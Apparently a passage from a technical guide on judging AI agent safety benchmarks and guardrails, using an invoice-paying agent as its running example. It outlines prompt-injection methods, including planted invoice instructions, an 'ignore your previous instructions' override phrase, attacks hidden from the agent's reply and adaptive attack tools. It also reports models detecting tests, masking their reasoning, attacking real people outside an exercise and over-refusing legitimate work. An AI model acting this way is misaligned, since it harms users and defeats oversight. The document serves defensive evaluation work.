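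Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety were almost uncorrelated (+0.02). At an earlier stage of the study, the correlation across the first seven models was −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising safe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. A developer who relied on that earlier result might have accepted a weaker refusal record to get a good monitor.

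Seven models are too few to reveal a trade-off. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 models had a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5, which is roughly what chance would produce if the scores were unrelated. For unrelated scores, the standard error of a rank correlation is 1/√(n − 1), or 0.41 with seven models and 0.24 with 18. Even with all 18, the margin of error is nearly ±0.5, so a correlation of +0.02 doesn't show that the two properties are unrelated. Leaving out one company's models changed the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the company.

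The individual scores are more informative than the correlations. GPT-4o-mini resists InjecAgent's attacks far better than Llama-3.1-8B but completes far more of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. A developer who used AgentHarm to choose between them for reading invoices would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which followed about two-thirds of InjecAgent's planted instructions, counting only valid responses.

### General capability as a hidden cause

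Two benchmarks can agree because both partly measure how capable a model is, which makes capability a confounder. Capability can raise or lower a safety score. A more capable model may be better at recognising a trap, but it is also better at completing an attacker's task once fooled.

Researchers can adjust for this with a partial correlation, which measures the link that remains after removing what capability predicts. In its basic form,

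partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability. If each benchmark has a correlation of 0.6 with capability and they have a correlation of 0.36 with each other, the partial correlation is zero. Their agreement would then be no evidence that they measure the same kind of safety.

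Wang and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA. How closely R-Judge results tracked capability depended on the scoring metric. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU. The correlation for specificity was +0.16, down from +0.85 with the first nine models.

Capability also correlated differently with different outcomes. The correlation was +0.60 for success on ordinary customer service tasks, but −0.44 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios. The −0.44 correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group from 21 models to 40, and the intervals for both figures included zero. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation was +0.08 with 21 models and +0.34 with 41. These results don't support a general rule that more capable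 models are either safer or more dangerous.

Models of similar capability can differ greatly in safety. Among three models with nearly equal capability scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Developers therefore can't use capability scores in place of a safety test. However, the capability scores come from MMLU and GPQA, which don't test planning or tool use, so adjusting for them removes only part of capability's influence on safety scores.

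### Tests of the same risk

The clearest agreement in the study is between two tests of willingness to help with harmful requests. Besides running AgentHarm, Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 forbidden prompts from the StrongREJECT test, each wrapped in three published jailbreak texts. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance correlated at +0.72 across 19 models. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was much weaker, at +0.13, and InjecAgent's correlation with jailbreak resistance was +0.21.

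The tests of the same behaviour agree more than the tests of different behaviours, as construct validity requires. Blanket caution doesn't seem to explain this pattern, because models with good AgentHarm scores were no more likely than others to refuse harmless prompts. However, the correlation of 0.72 has a wide 95% interval, from +0.17 to +0.97. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, two tests with a correlation of 0.72 would rank about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. At 0.17, they would do so for 56% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

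Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, which adds to the uncertainty. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would fall to +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90. Both tests also used OpenAI models as graders, although a Google grader produced nearly the same jailbreak scores. A developer worried about dishonest users can treat a jailbreak leaderboard as some evidence about harmful agent tasks, but shouldn't rely on it to choose between two models with similar scores.

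There is no comparable estimate for prompt injection, the main worry for the payment agent. Wang and colleagues ran AgentDojo on only five models, too few to compare its ranking with InjecAgent's, and Li and colleagues had ten InjecAgent scores of zero, which can't be used to rank those models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored as safer than GPT-5 on both b3 and INFUSE, but two unrelated tests would rank a single pair the same way half the time.

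There is also reason to expect benchmarks to disagree, because their attack texts differ. Debenedetti and colleagues tried several attack texts against GPT-4o within AgentDojo. The text from InjecAgent, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, succeeded in 5.7% of cases. A message that posed as the user and addressed the model by name succeeded in about half. Two benchmarks with the same tasks but different attack texts could therefore give very different success rates, and they could also rank models differently if some models are more sensitive than others to a particular wording.

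Even two versions of one benchmark can produce different scores. On AgentDojo's own leaderboard, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 7.3% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the Inspect Evals version, which uses its own software to run the agent, the rates were 31.4% and 8.5%. Claude was far safer in both, but GPT-4o's rate was about 16 points lower in the Inspect Evals version. A difference that large between versions could easily erase or reverse a gap of two or three points between models.

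A second benchmark is still worth consulting. Suppose models A and B are equally likely to be the safer one before testing, and each of two benchmarks has a 75% chance of identifying the safer model, with independent errors. If both favour A, the chance that A is safer rises from 75% with one benchmark to 90% with two (0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²)). If they disagree, the chance is 50%. The gain is smaller when the benchmarks share attack texts or tasks, because they may make the same mistake.

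### Reporting several scores or combining them

When benchmarks disagree, evaluators can report a profile, which gives a separate score for each risk. Wang and colleagues recommend stating what each score measures, how its scorer works and which decision it should inform. A profile keeps a weakness visible, and it can rule out models without any judgement about which risk matters more. For 12 of the 18 models in Wang and colleagues' study, another model scored at least as well on both InjecAgent and AgentHarm and better on at least one. A developer who cared only about these two risks could drop those 12 and choose among the other six.

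Each score added to a profile makes it harder to rule models out. If the scores were unrelated, a developer who dropped every model that another beat on all scores could expect to keep about 3.5 of 18 models with two scores, 6.9 with three and 10.3 with four. Li and colleagues propose a common set of eight to ten benchmarks that spans every risk category. This set would make models easier to compare but would rule out few of them, so the developer would still need a way to choose among the rest.

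The alternative is to combine the scores into a weighted total, but the weights can decide which model ranks higher. In the table of six models above, Qwen-2.5-72B does better than Claude 3 Haiku on InjecAgent, and Haiku does better on AgentHarm. With equal weights, Haiku scores 0.79 and Qwen 0.76. Qwen scores higher if InjecAgent's weight is above 58%. A firm whose agent takes orders only from trusted clerks, but reads invoices from anyone, has good reason to set the weight above that. A public chatbot that can't read outside documents would need more weight on AgentHarm, so a general safety index with fixed weights can't suit both.

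The weights should reflect how often the firm expects each kind of attack and how much a successful one would cost. Expected loss, the measure that reversed the ranking in the earlier example of summary and payment attacks, uses both factors directly.

But calculating the total requires an actual failure rate for each risk. AgentHarm gives partial credit for steps completed, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean that the model resists 77% of harmful requests. Some leaderboards put scores on a common scale by rescaling each one against the other models on the list, but then adding or removing a third model can change which of two models ranks higher. A total can also hide a dangerous weakness behind an unrelated strength, or leave out something important. For example, the calculation that favours Haiku leaves out its refusals of 60% of harmless but alarming prompts.

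For a particular agent, it is most defensible to start with the profile and calculate a total only at the end. The payment firm would keep the scores for the risks its agent faces, set a limit for each risk that could cause serious loss, and remove any model that exceeds a limit. It would then compare the remaining models on expected loss, using a range of plausible attack numbers and costs. If the same model has the lowest expected loss throughout the range, the exact weights don't matter. Otherwise, the firm should choose on price or usefulness, or test the finalists on its own invoices.

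Simple averaging makes more sense for tests of the same risk, because their separate errors partly cancel. If two injection benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their standardised scores has an estimated reliability of 0.67, by the standard formula 2r/(1 + r). Averaging an injection test with a test of harmful requests does not help in the same way, because the more stable number it produces measures a mixture of risks that may not match any agent the developer plans to build.

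## Whether a test result holds in deployment

The last of the five premises is that a difference between models persists once the agent is doing real work. Even if a test counts the right harm, has enough cases and uses the developer's own harness, its result may not hold in deployment. Attackers write new attacks, a model may act differently when it detects signs of a test, and the model or the software around it may change after the test.

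### What a fixed attack set can show

A fixed attack set is a collection of attacks that someone wrote in advance and replays unchanged against every model. An adaptive attacker sees how the target responds and changes the attack. Suppose a test replays 30 doctored invoices, and two of them get the payment agent to change an account number. A thief who has the same 30 invoices can use those two, and can also write a 31st after seeing the others fail. For the same tasks and the same access to the agent,

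share of tasks that some attack in the set breaks ≤ share of tasks that some possible attack breaks

A model's failure rate on a fixed set of attacks is a lower bound on how vulnerable it is to the best attacker. The share of real attacks that succeed may be lower than this rate, because many real attackers are careless or copy old attacks that the model already resists. The same model might fail on 1% of the crude attempts that reach a firm's inbox and on most attempts by someone who has studied it.

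The bound gets looser as the attacks age. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which released the data from an adaptive prompt injection contest, notes that other prompt injection benchmarks typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built on fixed templates, and that models now score almost perfectly on them. Model companies can train on published attacks or similar ones. If they do, a good score reflects both general resistance and familiarity with the attacks, and only attacks that the company hasn't seen can separate the two. Lakera withheld its strongest b3 attacks partly for this reason.

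Companies also replace benchmarks that are no longer informative. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Claude models had nearly saturated an older test called Agent Red Teaming, so a new one replaced it. The new test, built by the security firm Gray Swan with Anthropic and two government institutes, has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% of the time with 15 attempts. For the newer Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%.

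The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, and the result puts no limit on the rate for other kinds of attack.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

A defence that blocks a fixed set of attacks can still fail when attackers adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The study used automated methods that revise an attack based on the target's response, as well as a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

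Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. An adaptive attack on the same benchmark raised the rate to 96%. For two defences that change the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. The most resistant of four filters failed to prevent 71% of attacks.

These stress tests don't forecast how often attacks will succeed in deployment. The attackers had large computing budgets and could see a filter's confidence score when they attacked it. A thief who emails invoices to a firm learns only whether the money arrives, but can rent the same model and rehearse on it privately for weeks beforehand. Some attacks that worked in rehearsal would still fail against the firm's agent, because the thief would have rehearsed without the firm's instructions and tools. The firm's risk from a determined thief is probably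 somewhere between the success rates for fixed and adaptive attacks, but neither test can determine where.

Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing their rates between defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. A developer therefore can't use the results to rank the 12 defences. But the study does give reason to doubt that a near-zero score on old attacks means near-zero risk.

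Later work has found the same pattern. *PISmith* (2026) retested the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign on 13 benchmarks. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded, while an attacker model that had learned from its own failures often did. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Disguising requests in fixed ways had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks. That study concerns jailbreaks, but BrowseSafe++ found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for prompt injections.

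An adaptive test still gives only a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed, though a tighter one than a fixed set of attacks gives. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected group of scenarios, while their human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. When a developer's automated attacker finds nothing, a different attacker or a larger budget might still succeed.

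### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it.

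Participants' success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models had the lowest rates, but participants saw the models only under random names.

Even at a success rate of 0.5%, participants broke 13 of the 37 main scenarios at least once on Opus 4.5, because they made about 12,000 attempts. They broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks when the contest closed.

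The published rates are lower because they count an attack only if the agent also hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, hidden or not, in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its published rate. The published figures imply that Opus 4.5 did so in about 2%, four times its published rate. The published rates are relevant to a firm whose clerk reads the agent's summary and would act if it admitted the harmful action. The higher rates are more relevant if the agent can release payments without review.

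The contest also made attacks easier than they are in practice, because participants read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The paper therefore treats its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warns against using them as a measure of a deployed system's security.

The researchers then made a fixed test from 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks. They replayed each attack once against the 13 models and two others, omitting the computer-use attacks for models that can't read images. How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had first succeeded against.

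| Model the attack first defeated | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% on a second run | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% against Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% against the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that work on a strong model usually work on weak ones, but the reverse is rarely true. Every strong model will therefore have an attack success rate near zero on a fixed set of attacks collected on weak models, so developers can't use the set to tell which strong model is safer. Gray Swan's public sample is an extreme case, with 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models in the study. A developer who ran it on one of those closed models would get a rate near zero because of how the researchers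 chose the attacks.

Every model released after a fixed set of attacks is complete also has an advantage over the models that people attacked to build the set, because none of the attacks were developed against it. Across the whole replay, 2.5% of the attacks, or about 67, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those were among the 44 attacks that participants had developed against Opus 4.5. Without those 44, its rate would have been 1.7% or less.

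The advantage of not being in the contest doesn't explain every improvement. The replayed attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at most 369 of these attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro (nine for each of 41 scenarios). Even if all 369 worked again, the rest must have succeeded against it about 36% of the time, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate.

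Gray Swan keeps the contest current by repeating it with new models and scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. New scenarios make the contest harder to train for, but because of them, a rate from the August round isn't comparable with one from the first.

### Many attacks, few techniques

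Vendors sometimes advertise that their product has withstood, or learned from, thousands of attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks gives better protection. It ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

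The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attack methods. Under the most successful method, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. Training on the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, which used a different model or training method.

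The likely reason is that an attack tool rewarded for each success tends to find one trick that works and reuse it with new wording. Both tools include measures to encourage variety in the text of the attacks, but not in the techniques behind them. He and colleagues estimated how well the techniques in each tool's collection could explain a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. A tool that was also rewarded for new techniques reached about 0.60.

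The evidence that a bigger collection does harm is weak. As Zorz points out, in the main comparison one copy failed 19 of 40 tasks and the other failed 11, and the researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The p-value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.20, depending on how many tasks both copies failed. In the other three comparisons, the two copies differed by only one or two tasks. The study does show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, so an attack count alone is uninformative.

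Human attackers also reuse attacks. In the Arena, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Gray Swan found five such groups and traced four of them, including this one, to a single participant each.

Suppose the firm buys a test with 1,000 doctored invoices that use five techniques, 200 invoices each, and the results within a technique have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for clustered cases gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), so the test provides about as much information as ten independent attacks. Twenty invoices for each of 20 techniques would provide more information than the 1,000 invoices for five techniques. A developer should therefore ask a vendor how many techniques, routes and goals the attacks cover, and for the success rate of each.

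Training on more varied attacks also seems to help defenders. He and colleagues trained models on their more varied collection, using a method that also rewards finishing the user's task. Attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks across three trained models. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%. These results suggest that adaptive attacks don't succeed 90% of the time against every defence, but they come from small models and haven't been independently tested.

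### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations test whether a model takes harmful actions of its own accord, such as deceiving its operators.

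The figure doesn't mean that the model was sure, or that it acted differently as a result. Nor does it come from a prompt injection test. To apply it to an injection score, a developer would need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in such tests, how often it has it in real use, and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. If q is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test,

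attack success rate = q × (rate when it suspects) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, its measured attack success rate is 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, the rate in deployment is 9.1%. But if suspicion makes no difference to its behavior, the two rates are the same, however often it suspects a test. A developer who finds that a model suspects a test in most test cases mainly learns that the results contain little evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't.

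Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the records, a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hasn't reported whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

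It isn't obvious whether a test will overstate or understate the danger in deployment. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A payment agent might similarly carry out a planted instruction because it believes the test inbox is fake. The test would then overstate the danger in a real inbox, unless the agent believes that one is fake too. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

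For prompt injection, whether a test result carries over to deployment also depends on what made the model suspicious. If it was the planted line itself, the same line in a real invoice should have the same effect. If it was an inbox with six emails from companies called "Example Ltd", a real inbox will lack that cue. Developers can test this by running the same attacks in two settings, one obviously artificial and one built from copies of real correspondence with the personal details changed. If the attacks succeed at very different rates, that would be a reason to distrust public benchmarks with artificial settings.

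Reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is a weaker check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best of the models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Reasoning that never mentions testing is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't suspect a test.

Models' ability to recognize tests could also distort comparisons between them. If model A spots tests more often than model B and behaves better when it spots one, A's lead may shrink in deployment. Nobody can correct for this from the scores alone. Testing the shortlisted models under realistic conditions in the developer's own agent reduces the problem.

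### When the tested system changes

A benchmark score applies to a particular version of a model with particular settings and filters, and developers often use a slightly different configuration. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, and Anthropic chose which one to test based on the purpose of each evaluation. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat service improved how the model handled harmful requests. Developers who call the model directly with a different prompt may not get that improvement.

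A new model version can do better on some safety tests and worse on others. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on the external prompt injection benchmark, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, while its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two older models. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Upgrading from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 could therefore make an agent safer but also prevent it from doing some of its legitimate work.

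The provider's filters can also make results in deployment differ from those in testing. The Arena's organisers asked companies to turn their filters off, so its rates describe the models without them. VentureBeat gives Claude Opus 4.6's rate after 200 attempts through a graphical interface as 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Filters can change which model handles a request. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, describes how the older Opus 4.8 answers instead when Fable 5's filters flag a request. Anthropic had also planned some interventions that users wouldn't see, but withdrew them within 48 hours of a hostile reaction. The filters cover subjects such as biology and chemistry, so they would seldom affect the payment agent. But if the agent worked for a laboratory supplier, a model that the developer never tested might process some of the invoices.

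Reasoning settings can also affect how often attacks succeed. In the Arena's replay, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% against the variant that reasons first. Most of the other models were tested with reasoning off, but a developer may well turn it on. In b3, two small models did worse with more reasoning, so developers can't assume that more reasoning is always safer.

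A benchmark's scoring can also change. The reference page *Gray Swan* reports that the company and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Scores from before and after the correction could differ even if the model behaved identically.

Developers can deal with most of these changes by keeping each test's conditions fixed, recording them, and repeating the test when something changes.

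| Part of the test | What to fix or record | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, not a label such as "latest" | Before moving to another version |
| Settings | Effort, temperature and step limit | When any of them changes |
| Provider's filters | Whether they were on, and which model answered each call | After an announced change, and at regular intervals in case of an unannounced one |
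| Harness | Instructions, tool descriptions and permissions | After any edit, new tool or new skill |
| Attacks | Full text, technique, route and number of attempts | When new techniques appear |
| Scoring | The program or judge model, with its version | Rescore the saved runs instead |

The developer should keep the result for every case, not just the total. Suppose it replays 200 attacks before and after a model update, and successes rise from six to 14. Four attacks succeeded both times, two only on the old version, and ten only on the new one. If the update had no effect, the 12 attacks whose result changed would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time, so the update probably made the agent more vulnerable. Running both versions in the same week, before the provider withdraws the old one, rules out most other explanations.

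If an attack fails once after an update, that doesn't prove the update fixed the weakness. Attacks in the Arena often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had worked against before. An attack that works half the time will fail a single test half the time, but it will fail five in a row only about 3% of the time. The firm should therefore run each previously successful attack at least five times on the updated model.

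Keeping two sets of attacks also helps. The firm replays the first set unchanged to detect changes in the agent, and adds new attacks to the second, which it never publishes. If the attack success rate falls on the first set but not on the second, the model has probably become familiar with the old attacks without becoming much safer.

### When a fixed test is enough

These problems make a good score on a fixed test weak evidence of safety, but a poor score is still strong evidence of weakness, so the test is an inexpensive way to find bad models. A model that obeys planted instructions that have been public for two years is vulnerable even to attackers who don't adapt, because copying those instructions takes no skill.

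The Arena supports this use. Models ranked in broadly the same order in the replay as in the live contest, with the Claude models the most robust and the open-weight and Amazon models generally more vulnerable. Of the replayed attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL. A gap that wide doesn't depend on the details of the attack set, and measuring it required no participants or prize money. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model in the contest by a wide margin, did better in the replay than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

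A test with a fixed set of attacks works best for comparing models when they differ greatly, some of them fail often, and none has been specially trained on the attacks. It doesn't work when attacks almost never succeed against any of the models. On BrowseSafe++'s original attacks, GPT-5.5 looked slightly safer than Claude Sonnet 5, but once the attacker could adapt, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5. A developer who relied on the first result would have chosen the more vulnerable model.

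The firm can therefore use fixed attacks to cut a list of ten models to two or three, then spend its remaining budget on adaptive attacks against those. Testing two models on 20 tasks, with up to 250 attempts per task, takes at most 10,000 runs, or €1,000 at ten cents each. If that is too expensive, a few hours of manual attacks by people who know the agent are still worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues recommend that the designers of a defence try to break it themselves, since they are often best placed to see its weak points.

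Fixed tests also help predict how well a model will resist unskilled attackers, who may be most of the attackers a small firm faces. A model that resists every well-known attack will stop them. The firm still needs other protection against the rare attacker who prepares carefully, and that attacker matters more when the firm has more to lose.

### Comparing scores with real incidents

The most direct way to check a benchmark would be to see whether models with better scores suffer fewer successful attacks in use. Li and colleagues found no agent safety benchmark that anyone had validated against real incidents, so developers have no measured basis for converting a benchmark's attack success rate into a rate in deployment.

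Such a study would be difficult. Researchers would need to know how many attacks each agent faced, not just how many succeeded, because a popular model will have more incidents even if it is safer. They would have to separate the model's effect from that of the harness and its guardrails. They would also miss attacks that nobody noticed, and the Arena shows that agents can carry out a harmful action and return a reply with no trace of it. Companies have little reason to publish the incidents they find.

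One firm's records are also too few to show whether a test result holds in deployment. If the payment agent receives 50 doctored invoices a year and each has a 2% chance of success, the firm has a 36% chance of a year without a loss. If each has a 4% chance of success, the firm still has a 13% chance of such a year. A year without a loss could therefore happen at either rate, and firms would have to pool their records to tell the two rates apart.

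Tests on live products come closer to real conditions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty, which pays people for finding indirect injections that work against production agent harnesses. The harnesses are real, but the participants are still invited attackers working for prizes. The firm could run a small version of this test by sending itself a few doctored invoices each month, blocking payments to the test accounts, and recording whether the agent, a guardrail or the clerk stopped each invoice.

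## How well guardrails work and what they cost

Before adding a guardrail, a developer needs to know how many attacks it stops, how often it interferes with harmless work, and how much it slows the agent down.

### Where a guardrail can act

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in an invoice for the payment agent to replace a supplier's account number. A developer can intervene at five points between the invoice's arrival and the edit to the supplier record.

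| Point | What the guardrail does | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Scans the invoice before the model reads it | A false account number with no instruction attached |
| Proposed action | Compares the requested edit with what the clerk asked for | An edit that looks like part of the job |
| Flow of data | Keeps values from an invoice out of certain tools or fields | A harmful value that the rules allow |
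| Permissions | Denies the agent the tool for editing supplier records | Misuse of the tools it keeps |
| Human approval | Shows the edit to the clerk first | An edit the clerk approves without checking |

Permissions are usually the cheapest of these guardrails. Ordinary code enforces them, so no wording in an invoice can change them. If the payment agent never needs to edit supplier records, the firm should remove the tool for editing them. The attack will then fail however the model responds. But the agent still needs a tool for drafting payments, and permission to use it doesn't show that a particular payment is right.

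Some systems therefore also check whether the conditions for an action are met. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) labels each tool call "ready", "waiting" or "forbidden". A call is waiting if the agent is allowed to make it but it depends on something the system hasn't verified yet. For example, a draft payment could wait until the agent has matched the invoice with an order.

Developers also have to choose what happens when a guardrail detects a problem. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Oracle that can allow the action, return feedback so that the agent can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block the action. If several checks disagree, the most restrictive response applies.

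A check may also fail to finish. MAS-Guard has an optional time limit for checks, and if a check exceeds it, the action goes ahead. This keeps the agent working when a check is slow, but an attacker who can slow the check down can get past it. For payments, it would be safer to block the action until the check finishes.

### Misses and false alarms

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of real attacks that it lets through. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that it blocks or flags. To work out how many of its alarms are real, a developer also needs to know how common attacks are. If r is the share of cases that are hostile, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate,

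share of alarms that are real = r(1 − m) / (r(1 − m) + f(1 − r))

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, of which 100 are hostile. A guardrail that misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless calls will catch 90 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 57 is real. Accuracy is a useless measure here because this guardrail classifies 99.5% of calls correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly.

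Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the guardrail caught all 100, that share would be one in 51. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009%.

Whether 5,000 false alarms are too many depends on how long the alarms take to review and how much harm the attacks would have done. If a person spends a minute on every alarm, reviewing them all takes about 85 hours. That is well worth the time if each of the 90 attacks would have diverted €4,200, but not if most would only have spoiled a summary, or if reviewers who see 56 false alarms for every real one stop reading them carefully.

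The number of false alarms also depends on where the developer puts the check. Suppose the payment agent processes 10,000 invoices a year, 50 of them doctored, and makes ten tool calls per invoice. With the same error rates, a check on each invoice would catch 45 attacks and raise about 50 false alarms. If each doctored invoice leads to one hostile call, a check on every call would also catch 45 attacks but raise about 500 false alarms. Checking only the calls that change something would avoid many of those.

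### A classifier that reads incoming text

LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guardrails that Meta uses in production, has three parts (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, checks text for attacks. AlignmentCheck, a language model, checks the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. CodeShield scans the code the agent writes for security flaws.

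To protect the payment agent, PromptGuard would work as follows.

1. The harness extracts the text of an invoice but doesn't yet add it to the context.
2. It splits the text into segments of up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), which is the most the classifier can read at once.
3. The classifier gives each segment a score between 0 and 1.
4. If any score is above a threshold that the developer has set, the harness withholds the invoice from the model or alerts someone.

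Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends that developers scan text segments in parallel and train the classifier further on text from their own application.

According to its model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the classifier labels text as malicious if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. This narrow definition clearly covers "Ignore your previous instructions", but it may not cover a polite note saying that a supplier's bank details have changed. The first version also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful.

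Meta published these results for English text.

| Version | AUC | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Delay per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. PromptGuard 1 has almost as high an AUC as its successors, but at a 1% false positive rate it missed nearly four-fifths of attacks. Developers should therefore ask for the miss rate at the threshold they plan to use.

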